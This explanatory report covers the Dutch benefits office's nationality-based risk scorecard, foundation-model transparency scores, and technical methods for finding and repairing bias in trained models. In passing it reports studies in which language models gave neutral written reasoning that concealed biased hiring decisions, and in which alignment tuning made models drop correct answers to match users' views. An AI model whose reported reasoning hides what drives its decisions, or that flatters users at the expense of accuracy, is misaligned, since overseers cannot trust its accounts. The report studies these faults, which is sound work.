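One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The office's director told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score, so the 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants. She added that this indicator alone could never produce a high score. The office dropped it in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

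The regulator found the indicator discriminatory and unnecessary. Foreigners' right to the benefit depends on whether they live in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that.

The regulator found that the model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch, although many accounts say it penalised them. But the office did break the law by keeping data on second nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that in May 2018 the office still held this data on more than 1.4 million people in its systems, four years after it should have deleted it.

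#### What investigators could not establish

The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013. The regulator could confirm this only from March 2016, because nobody had documented the earlier training. In July 2017, the tax authority had told the regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director admitted this was wrong or incomplete.

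The office also looked for organised fraud by counting applications from each nationality. An order from July 2013 called for these figures monthly. The employee responsible later deleted the searches, citing privacy law, and only one result was found, in an employee's own files. The regulator therefore couldn't establish whether the searches had run every month or what the office had done with them.

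In other cases the authority kept records but failed to search them. In 2019 it moved old files into a closed "data vault", though it should already have deleted them. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, admits that nobody searched the vault for two major parliamentary inquiries. The letter mentions at least 64 million unsorted files, while a note published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, puts the whole vault at about 4 billion.

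Parents have also had trouble getting their own records. In November 2019, a minister promised them their files within a month. Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 debate, shows members of parliament still discussing parents who hadn't received them.

#### How many families, and at what cost

More than 69,000 parents asked the government to review their cases. About 60 percent of those the government recognised as victims received the minimum of €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). By the end of 2025 the government had paid out over €1.7 billion. Dividing this by the average suggests that roughly 42,000 parents received compensation. Payments for additional losses are extra.

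The sums parents received are still in dispute. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (July 2026) responds to parliamentary questions asked after the newspaper NRC reported that some parents may have received too much.

IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports a €2.75 million fine for the nationality data. The compensation is more than 600 times as large. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

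#### What the algorithm caused

Only part of the €1.7 billion can be counted as the cost of a biased algorithm, because the model selected applications to check and people decided what happened next. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018, far fewer than the number of parents who received compensation. This estimate is rough because the office also said it checked every application scoring above 0.8, which could have meant more than 100 in some months.

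Official inquiries put much of the blame on how the office enforced the rules, and switching off the model wouldn't have changed that. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and a government advisory committee found that the office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. In two fraud investigations, staff also discriminated without using the model, by requesting the details of every applicant with a particular nationality.

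The model still contributed to the harm by making non-Dutch parents more likely to face a check by an office that treated mistakes severely. The employees couldn't see the indicators, so they couldn't tell when a case had been sent to them partly because of nationality.

The scorecard was simple enough for an employee to read, but staff couldn't see how it worked because the office didn't show it to them. Investigators could only partly examine it because nobody had documented its early versions. A more explainable type of model would not have solved either problem.

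The tax authority's records remain a concern. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses press reports that the regulator considered more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal, often because the tax authority had not justified using them. The tax authority replied that the regulator had only raised doubts.

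### What developers of general-purpose models disclose

The Dutch benefits office trained its own model, but many companies now build products on general-purpose models, such as large language models, trained by other companies. They depend on whatever those developers choose to disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this by scoring developers on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The latest results are in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to documents about pretraining.

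| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between, averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

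Part of the fall since 2024 may be because the 2025 edition used new questions and covered some new companies. But some companies have clearly become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 and no longer does. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The scores also describe models that developers have since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

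A benchmark for German public bodies gives a somewhat better picture. *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the European Union's AI Act calls for, and the average was 64 percent. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the act in mind, scored highest at 90 percent. The two averages aren't comparable, because the questions differ and *MÖVE* scores models while the index scores companies.

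#### What a company building on the model can't find out

Suppose the bank builds a chatbot for loan customers on one of the less transparent models. It can test the chatbot's answers, but it may not be able to find out how much of the training text was in a dialect its customers speak, or what instructions the developer gave the people who wrote training examples. If the chatbot serves some customers worse than others, the bank won't know whether to blame the training data or its own additions.

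The bank can't fully rely on published test results either. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without being any better with real customers.

The developer may also change the model after the bank has tested it, either by updating it or by serving a quantized version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save computing power. Either change could alter the model's answers. The index covers whether developers publish a change log and say which version customers get. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes new disclosure duties for the period after release. It scores providers on what outsiders can verify, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

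Companies don't always hear about flaws that affect them. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, partly because they lack legal protection. Others tell only one developer, even when the flaw affects several companies' models. Longpre and Appel propose a central body that would pass each report on to everyone affected.

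The bank does have some choice. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, developers who sell mainly to businesses score about five times as high as the others for disclosing how they build their models. A large customer may also get unpublished information under contract, which the index wouldn't capture.

### The case for secrecy

Companies and governments can reasonably keep some of this information private. If a developer that spent heavily on choosing its training data disclosed those choices, its rivals could copy the work for free. Training data and decision records may contain personal details. If a benefits office publishes exactly how its model scores applications, fraudsters can adjust theirs to avoid scrutiny.

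Trade secrecy can also hide serious faults. Matthews describes DNA-matching software in New York whose code defence experts could not examine for years. When a court allowed an expert to review it confidentially, the expert found poor software quality and an undisclosed method that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, officials first claimed trade secrecy when people asked why their Medicaid benefits had dropped. Forced disclosure later revealed wrong input data and basic statistical flaws in the formula.

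The New York review shows that an independent expert can examine a system without revealing its code to competitors. Matthews particularly objects to software companies that use contracts or legal threats to stop researchers from publishing test results. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although a company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose from disclosure.

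Privacy is a good reason to delete or restrict access to personal data, but it rarely requires an organisation to delete its record of how it used them. The Dutch benefits office could have deleted applicants' details and still kept a note of each search by nationality, with its date, its purpose and what followed. The regulator could then have answered the questions it had to leave open, and the notes needn't have named any applicant.

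The risk that applicants will game a scorecard depends on the indicator and on who sees it. An applicant could lie about the distance to a childcare centre but can't easily change nationality, so hiding the nationality indicator did little to prevent fraud. The risk is also a better reason to keep a scorecard from the public than from the employees who check the applications.

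## Why bias is hard to remove from one part of a trained system

In ordinary software, a wrong rule is written in specific lines of code. If a lending program subtracts 20 points from anyone on parental leave, a programmer can find and delete that line, and the rest of the program will work as before. A trained model may have learned the same penalty without having any single parameter that represents parental leave. A gap in salary payments, a change in working hours and a new insurance policy can each contribute a little to the penalty, through thousands of parameters that also affect other applicants' scores.

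Deleting one of these inputs often removes little of the bias, because the others carry much of the same information. In the earlier example, a model that used only postcodes reproduced 12.8 points of the staff's 20-point bias. Suppose the bank also records which of two schools each applicant attended, and 90 percent of each group went to its own school, regardless of postcode. A model with both features reproduces 15.6 points of the bias. If an engineer then deletes the postcode and retrains the model, the gap falls only to 12.8 points, because the model can still infer most applicants' group from their school.

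### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper, is the standard account of this problem and the basis for much of the research on AI debt. In it, Sculley, Holt and colleagues call the problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the weight that the model gives to all its other inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input, changing a training setting or selecting data differently can have the same effect.

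Engineers can limit entanglement by building several separate models and combining their answers, but the accuracy of the combined answer then depends on how the models' errors overlap. Suppose three models vote on 100 loan applicants, and each is wrong about a different ten. The majority is then always right. Engineers improve the first model until it is wrong about only six applicants, but those six are among the ten that the second model gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about six applicants, even though the first model makes fewer errors than before.

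Sculley and colleagues also suggest measuring how predictions change for separate slices of the data. For a fairness repair, this means comparing all groups after the change, including those the team wasn't trying to help.

Their account draws on engineers' experience at Google and doesn't measure how often entanglement spoils a repair or by how much. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since many changes have effects too small to matter, and a simple model with a few unrelated inputs may be barely entangled. Entanglement is mainly an obstacle to changing one part of a model while leaving the rest alone. In the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, the researchers changed the label and let retraining adjust all the parameters, as they intended.

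### Corrections on top of corrections

A team that doesn't want to change a working model can train a second, smaller model to correct its output. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. The first correction is quick to build, but every later change to the original model has to account for the correction.

Suppose the bank's model scores self-employed applicants 0.08 too low, and a second model learns to add 0.08 to their scores. A year later, another team improves the original model, so that its scores for these applicants are only 0.02 too low. The second model still adds 0.08, so the final scores are now 0.06 too high. Improving the original model has made the bank's decisions less accurate, at least until somebody retrains the second model.

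A company that layers several corrections on a model can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. They recommend giving the original model the features it needs to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model. Bogner and colleagues list such layers, known as correction cascades, among their antipatterns.

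### One score, several users

Other teams often use a model's output without its developers knowing, for example by building systems on scores stored in a shared database. Sculley and colleagues call these systems undeclared consumers.

Suppose the bank discovers that its model scores minority applicants 0.10 too low, so it lowers the approval threshold for this group from 0.70 to 0.60. (Whether the law allows this is a separate question.) But the same raw score also sets each customer's credit limit, at $20,000 × (score − 0.5), and the marketing department offers a cheaper card to everyone who scores at least 0.70. The table compares two customers who are equally likely to repay.

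| | Majority customer | Minority customer |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of repayment | 75% | 75% |
| Raw score | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Loan approved | Yes | Yes |
| Credit limit | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Offer of a cheaper card | Yes | No |

An audit of approvals would show that the repair had worked, even though the minority customer still gets a lower limit and no offer. The lower limit can also affect later scores. If both customers put $2,000 on their cards each month, the minority customer uses 67 percent of their limit and the other customer uses 40 percent. A model that treats heavy use of credit as a sign of risk will then lower the minority customer's score again.

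The bank could instead correct the raw score by adding 0.10 for the minority. The credit limits and card offers would then be right. But if nobody tells the lending department, it will keep its threshold of 0.60 for minority applicants and approve those with a 60 percent chance of repayment, while requiring 70 percent from everyone else. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem more generally. A system that uses a miscalibrated signal adapts to the error, so correcting the signal without notice can disrupt the system.

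Huang and colleagues, who work for the credit-scoring company FICO, see similar problems in real lending systems. A scoring model typically receives live data from one component and passes its result to another, which applies the lender's rules. Engineers can test each component separately and still miss an unfair result that arises only when the components work together. Even if they find the component at fault, retraining it may change how others behave. Tukur and colleagues write that AI debts often stay hidden as they spread through tightly connected systems.

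### Hiding bias without removing it

Sometimes a repair changes the property a test measures but leaves most of the bias in the model. Word embeddings are the classic example. They represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Embeddings trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated the difference between the lists for "he" and "she", called it the gender direction, and adjusted words such as "nurse" to be neutral along it.

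Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much bias this repair left behind. They took the 500 words with the strongest original male bias and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used a program to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9 percent of the words before the repair and 92.5 percent after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 repaired words, then used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent for unrepaired words. With a second repair method, which tried to confine gender to a single number during training, the classifier was right 96.5 percent of the time.

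After the repair, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring model built on these embeddings could therefore still learn to treat such words alike. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can measure bias but doesn't determine it. The percentages come from the most biased words, so they don't describe the whole vocabulary.

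#### Inside language models

A modern language model processes text in successive layers, each of which calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property in these activations. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), probes could usually predict from the activations whether a model would give a stereotyped answer about gender. This was true even in layers where the researchers had found little biased attention (attention is the mechanism that combines information from different tokens). Disabling the few components that look most biased might therefore leave much of this information in place.

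Training a model to avoid offensive answers can even strengthen its biased associations while reducing bias in its direct answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B on prompts about racial stereotypes. Some prompts asked directly whether the model agreed with a stereotype. Others asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean no bias either way.

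Sun and colleagues traced this to the aligned model's activations, which represented the two words as colours when the context was ambiguous. This probably failed to trigger whatever the model had learned about race during alignment. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words in a smaller Llama model with ones from a phrase that was clearly about race. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

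This explanation also casts doubt on the result, because if the model treats "black" as a colour, some of the pairings may reflect the ordinary use of black for bad things rather than prejudice against people. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, only 38.5 percent of the aligned model's pairings were biased. Still, the result is consistent with a study by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), in which further training on human preferences reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

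Models that process images show a similar gap. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models on more than 800 generated pictures of workers whose sex wasn't visible, covering 15 occupations. Three of the models almost always wrote "the person" when asked to describe the pictures, but when asked to guess the worker's sex, all four called 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers male, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

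The researchers then compared the activations for parts of each picture with those for words like "father" and "mother". For some occupations, such as babysitter, the activations were more female-associated even though the model's answer was male. On average, the female association peaked in the middle-to-late layers and weakened before the output. Companies increasingly feed a model's internal representations into image search, ranking or hiring tools. Such a tool can pick up these associations without using the model's carefully neutral text.

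In the study of perceived competence described earlier, Fuentes and Mueller found the pattern for expertise by averaging a model's activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for beginners' sentences. Adding this pattern to the activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. In a larger Gemma model, low-income, Hispanic and Black users scored high on expertise, so the differences between groups didn't always follow stereotypes.

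#### When a local edit works

A model that represents gender or race isn't necessarily unfair. A translation model has to encode that "she" refers to a woman, so a probe that detects this information hasn't found a fault. The model becomes unfair when the information affects a decision it shouldn't, and it may be possible to block that effect without erasing everything connected with gender or race.

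Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did roughly this for hiring. They used artificial examples to find the directions in a model's activations that correspond to race and gender. As the model assessed each résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. Differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network.

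This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that bias can't be removed without retraining, since Karvonen and Marks did no retraining. It is only a partial counterexample to the idea that bias is distributed, because they edited every layer. Their success is also consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's findings. An edited model can still contain traces of gender and yet treat men and women almost equally in the decisions the researchers tested, though those traces might still affect other decisions.

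### What a pretrained model passes on

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Most adapt an existing one, either by writing instructions for it (prompting) or by continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task (fine-tuning). Researchers disagree about how much of the original model's bias remains after adaptation.

Fine-tuning can leave a pretrained model's bias in place. In a linear model, for example, each training example changes a feature's weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the feature's value, so if the feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. If a pretrained model penalises foreign degrees and nobody in a bank's fine-tuning data has one, the bank's model will keep the same penalty, however carefully the bank has checked its own data.

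Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made a more general version of this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and tested it on image models. They added a yellow square to some photographs of dogs, trained a model on them, and adapted it to other tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a picture still made the adapted model more likely to misclassify it. When the researchers put squares on random pictures in the new training data, so that the squares were unrelated to the labels, retraining the whole network removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer did not.

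They also found inherited bias about people. One model learned to judge age from photographs in which older men and younger women were overrepresented. After they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age, the model still tended to judge men as old.

#### Evidence that the original model matters most

Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so we would expect its biases to survive. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias after Prompting*, using 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model matched the pronoun to the worker in that occupation when the pronoun was male. In all four models they tested, the results before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

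The average bias can shrink even when the biases before and after a change are highly correlated. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percent, but the same occupations continued to lean male or female. The pattern also largely survived instruction tuning. In the Mistral and Falcon model families, the biases of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions had a correlation above 0.98.

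In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per dataset. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as "90% survival" to one described as "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the result held for another pair of models. But most of these biases concern reasoning, not the treatment of groups, so the study is only indirect evidence about discrimination.

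#### Evidence that later training matters most

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. It recognised surgeons less often when the biography used "she". Reducing gender bias in the pretrained model hardly helped, and male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely to get the right label. Even a version trained only on the biographies, with no pretraining, showed much the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93.

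The fine-tuning data explained the differences much better. A 10 percent increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in how often the model recognised women relative to men. But the pretrained model remained almost as biased when the researchers balanced the number of men and women in each occupation. The counts seem to have reflected deeper differences in how people write about men and women, which balancing the counts doesn't change.

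*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also attributes most of the variation in final bias to the fine-tuning data. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a model fine-tuned to reduce bias could stay less biased when developers later fine-tuned it for another task.

Later training can also create a fault that the pretrained model hardly had. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer because of a misleading cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion. One model did this 5.3 percent of the time after pretraining and 57.7 percent of the time after the first round of fine-tuning. The internal pattern behind these errors already existed in pretrained models, but alignment made it three to five times as strong.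 The large hiring experiment described earlier similarly found that alignment increased the weight models gave to race, sex and disability.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the experiments changed different things. Prompting changes no parameters, and retraining the last layer changes few. Steed and colleagues retrained a fairly small model on a large dataset whose strong biases could easily outweigh what the model had learned before. The effect of the yellow squares persisted when the new data contained nothing to contradict it. A company therefore has to test the finished system, because a fair original model may not stay fair and clean fine-tuning data may not repair an unfair one.

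### When the developer only rents the model

Many companies use a model through an application programming interface (API). They send text to the supplier's computers and get text back, usually without access to the parameters, the activations or the training data. If the bank's loan chatbot treats some customers worse because of its pretraining, the bank can rewrite the instructions, filter the answers, complain to the supplier or choose another model. Some suppliers also offer fine-tuning, but they decide which parts of the model it can change.

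Instructions are the easiest of these to change, and in simple tests they often reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks tested four warnings against discrimination on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With plain résumés, the warnings left little bias. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 percent, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The models gave neutral justifications in their written reasoning, which never revealed the bias.

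The suppliers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may follow such warnings better. But Sivakumar and colleagues also tested instructions, and none reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups. An ordinary API customer can't make the internal edit that worked for Karvonen and Marks, because it requires access to the model's activations. Only the supplier can make it, and a supplier with thousands of customers has to consider how the change would affect all of them.

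Switching suppliers can also be expensive. Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine-learning code may make up at most 5 percent of a mature system, and that most of the rest is "glue code" that gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code tends to tie a system to one package's peculiarities. They advise putting a common interface around the package so that engineers can replace it more easily. The bank would still have to repeat its bias tests after switching.

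### How an institution comes to depend on the scores

People and organisations adapt to a model much as other software does. After five years, the bank may use the lending model's scores to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. Investors may have agreed to buy only loans with scores above 0.75, and branch managers may have sales targets based on how many customers qualify. A correction that raises many people's scores by 0.10 would affect the bank's reserves, its contracts with investors and its managers' bonuses, even though nobody's ability to repay has changed.

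These arrangements give people inside the bank reasons to oppose a repair. The risk department may prefer a known error to an unfamiliar score, because it can compare this year's figures with last year's. Huang and colleagues note that lenders need consistent results over time, that new versions must remain compatible with older components, and that some methods for reducing bias behave unpredictably. A regulator who has approved one version may also want an explanation of the next. Changing a few numbers can therefore create work mostly for people outside the software team.

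Dependence also grows through habits that nobody has written down. A loan officer may routinely approve anyone who scores above 0.80, and a collections team may call customers with low scores first. Sculley and colleagues give an example from data management, in which a company changes its product numbering but keeps both the old and new numbers as features in a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, not knowing that the model still relies on them for some products.

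The bank can find some of these dependencies by asking each department how it uses the scores, but people forget, and engineers in a hurry tend to use whatever data is easiest to reach. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend access restrictions or formal service agreements. If a department has to register before it can read the scores, the bank will at least know whom to contact before changing them.

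## What repair takes, from changed thresholds to full retraining

Once the bank knows who uses its scores, it has to decide how extensive the repair should be. The table lists the options from least to most extensive.

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or output filter | The request or the answer | Access to inputs and outputs | Everything the model has learned |
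| Group thresholds | The cut-off for a decision | Scores, past outcomes, each person's group | The scores and their other uses |
| Reweighted data | How much each record counts | Training data with groups | Wrong labels, missing kinds of people |
| Constrained training | The training objective | Training data with groups, a chosen criterion | Gaps that the criterion doesn't cover |
| Editing or unlearning | Some activations or parameters | The model's internals | Whatever the edit misses |
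| Retraining the last layer | The final step from internal patterns to answer | Parameters, balanced data | The internal patterns |
| Full retraining | All parameters | All data and code, computing power | Faults in the data or label |
| New label or purpose | What the model predicts | Records of the new outcome | Unequal recording of that outcome |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone uses the system | Authority to stop it | Past harm |

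More extensive repairs don't always take longer. Retraining a small lending model may take minutes, while a new threshold that an engineer can set in moments may take the bank's lawyers months of work.

### Instructions and filters

An output filter blocks certain answers. In 2015, Google's photo service labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label. Wired found in 2018 that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing. The filter quickly stopped the insulting label, but users lost part of the search function and the model was no better at classifying such pictures.

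Developers can also change the instructions given to a language model. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of instruction with four kinds of further training on seven models. One test used BBQ questions, in which the text doesn't reveal which of two people is the right answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not follow the stereotype.

| Treatment | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
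|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Warning about bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 56.5 |
| Model rewrites the question first | 95.5 | 92.1 | 80.7 | 92.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Fine-tuning on unstereotyped answers | 52.1 | 81.2 | 44.4 | not tested |
| General safety training | 46.1 | 47.3 | 38.8 | not tested |

Instructions worked much better than training on this test, and safety training made all three models worse. But the researchers told the models to choose one of the two people, so a model that picked at random would score about 50. They also counted replies that reversed the stereotype as successes, so a model that always chose the wheelchair user over the jogger would get a perfect score. The fine-tuned models were trained on a different kind of task, which may be why they improved so little.

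The gains also depend on the task. Rewriting the question raised GPT-4o mini's score by 45 points on BBQ but by only 5 in longer conversations. The warnings that Karvonen and Marks tested in hiring worked only on plain résumés.

Instructions meant to reduce bias can also make a model less accurate or more biased. Sivakumar and colleagues tested an instruction that cut one model's average bias about occupations from 28.2 to 18.0 percent but lowered its accuracy from 92.8 to 77.1 percent. In another model, the same instruction cut bias from 27.8 to 16.4 percent and slightly raised accuracy. A different instruction increased the first model's bias to 32.3 percent. A company therefore has to test each instruction on its own model and task.

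### Separate thresholds for each group

If a model gives scores, the bank can keep the model and use a different threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose the thresholds. The simpler version of their method aims for equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. It works like this:

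1. Collect the scores, outcomes and group membership of past borrowers.
2. For each group and each possible threshold, calculate what share of reliable borrowers and what share of defaulters the bank would approve.
3. Pick a target share of reliable borrowers, and find the threshold that reaches it in each group.
4. Calculate the bank's total profit at those thresholds.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other targets, and keep the most profitable one.

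Suppose group A has 800 reliable applicants and 200 who would default, and group B has 80 and 20. A repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $5,000.

| Threshold | A: reliable approved | A: defaulters approved | B: reliable approved | B: defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 45% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 8% |

With a threshold of 0.70 for everyone, the bank earns $418,000 but approves 80 percent of reliable applicants in group A and 60 percent in group B. It can equalize these rates at 80 percent by lowering group B's threshold to 0.60, which earns $409,000, or at 60 percent by raising group A's threshold to 0.80, which earns $408,000. The method lowers group B's threshold, which reduces the bank's profit by about 2 percent.

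The bank now approves 45 percent of group B's defaulters and 25 percent of group A's, so its decisions still don't meet equalised odds. To equalise approval rates among both repayers and defaulters, it would usually have to decide some cases at random. It would set two thresholds for a group, approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one, and draw lots for those in between.

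Hardt and colleagues tested rules for setting loan thresholds on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of its borrowers repay. They compared the profit under each rule with the maximum the lender could earn by choosing each racial group's threshold purely for profit. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent of that maximum, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalised odds 80.2 percent, and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Equalised odds cost the lender so much because it had to be as inaccurate for every group as for the one whose repayment the score predicted worst.

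The bank needs to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, information it may not be allowed to ask for or use. Adjusting thresholds also doesn't make the scores more informative. Hardt and colleagues recommend investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

### Reweighted data

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. The usual weight for a record from group a with label y is:

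weight = (share of records from group a × share of records with label y) / share of records with both

Suppose a bank's staff approved 350 of 500 applicants from group A and 250 of 500 from group B. Approvals in group A get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.35 = 0.86, and refusals get 1.33. In group B, approvals get 1.2 and refusals 0.8. The weighted approval rate is then 60 percent in both groups, and a model trained on the weighted records gains less accuracy by using postcode as a proxy for group.

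The bank needs group data for training but not for later decisions. However, the method doesn't identify which refusals were unjust. If staff refused a reliable applicant from group B out of prejudice, that case still counts as a refusal, but with less weight.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reweighting and seven other methods to 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model. On average, reweighting raised the share of the disadvantaged group who got the favourable decision from 34.8 to 38.5 percent and lowered it for the advantaged group from 48.9 to 44.6 percent, which reduced the gap between the groups by a little over half.

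### Constrained training

Developers can also build a limit on unfairness into the training objective. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe a method that works with most ordinary training programs. Suppose the bank wants the fewest errors while keeping the gap between two groups' approval rates below a limit c. The method adds a penalty for breaking the limit in either direction:

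L = error + λ₁ × (rate A − rate B − c) + λ₂ × (rate B − rate A − c)

It then alternates between training a model and adjusting the penalties λ:

1. Start with equal penalties.
2. Convert the penalties into a cost for each possible decision on each record, and train a model that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure how far the new model breaks each limit. For limit k, add η × (size of the breach) to a running total θₖ, where η sets the size of the steps.
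4. Set the new penalties to λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + the sum of exp(θ) over all limits), where B caps their total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither retraining nor new penalties would improve the average result by more than a small, preset amount.

The result is a collection of models. For each applicant, the bank picks one at random and follows its decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

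Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the groups are the same size and the penalty for favouring group A is 0.1. The penalty then adds 0.2 to the loss for approving someone from group A and subtracts 0.2 for someone from group B. For an applicant with a probability p of default, the expected loss is 1 − p for refusing, and for approving it is p + 0.2 in group A and p − 0.2 in group B. The rule with the lowest expected loss therefore approves people from group A if their risk is below 40 percent and people from group B if it is below 60 percent. Without the penalty, the cut-off would be 50 percent for both.

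In this example, constrained training produces separate thresholds inside the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, an advantage of this method is that the bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it decides. But without the group as an input, the model has to estimate it from features such as the postcode, so a member of group B who lives among members of group A may get little benefit.

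### How the methods compare

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, a 2025 study of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 44.8 percent used methods that act during training and 37.9 percent changed the data beforehand. Developers choosing between these approaches can draw on several large comparisons.

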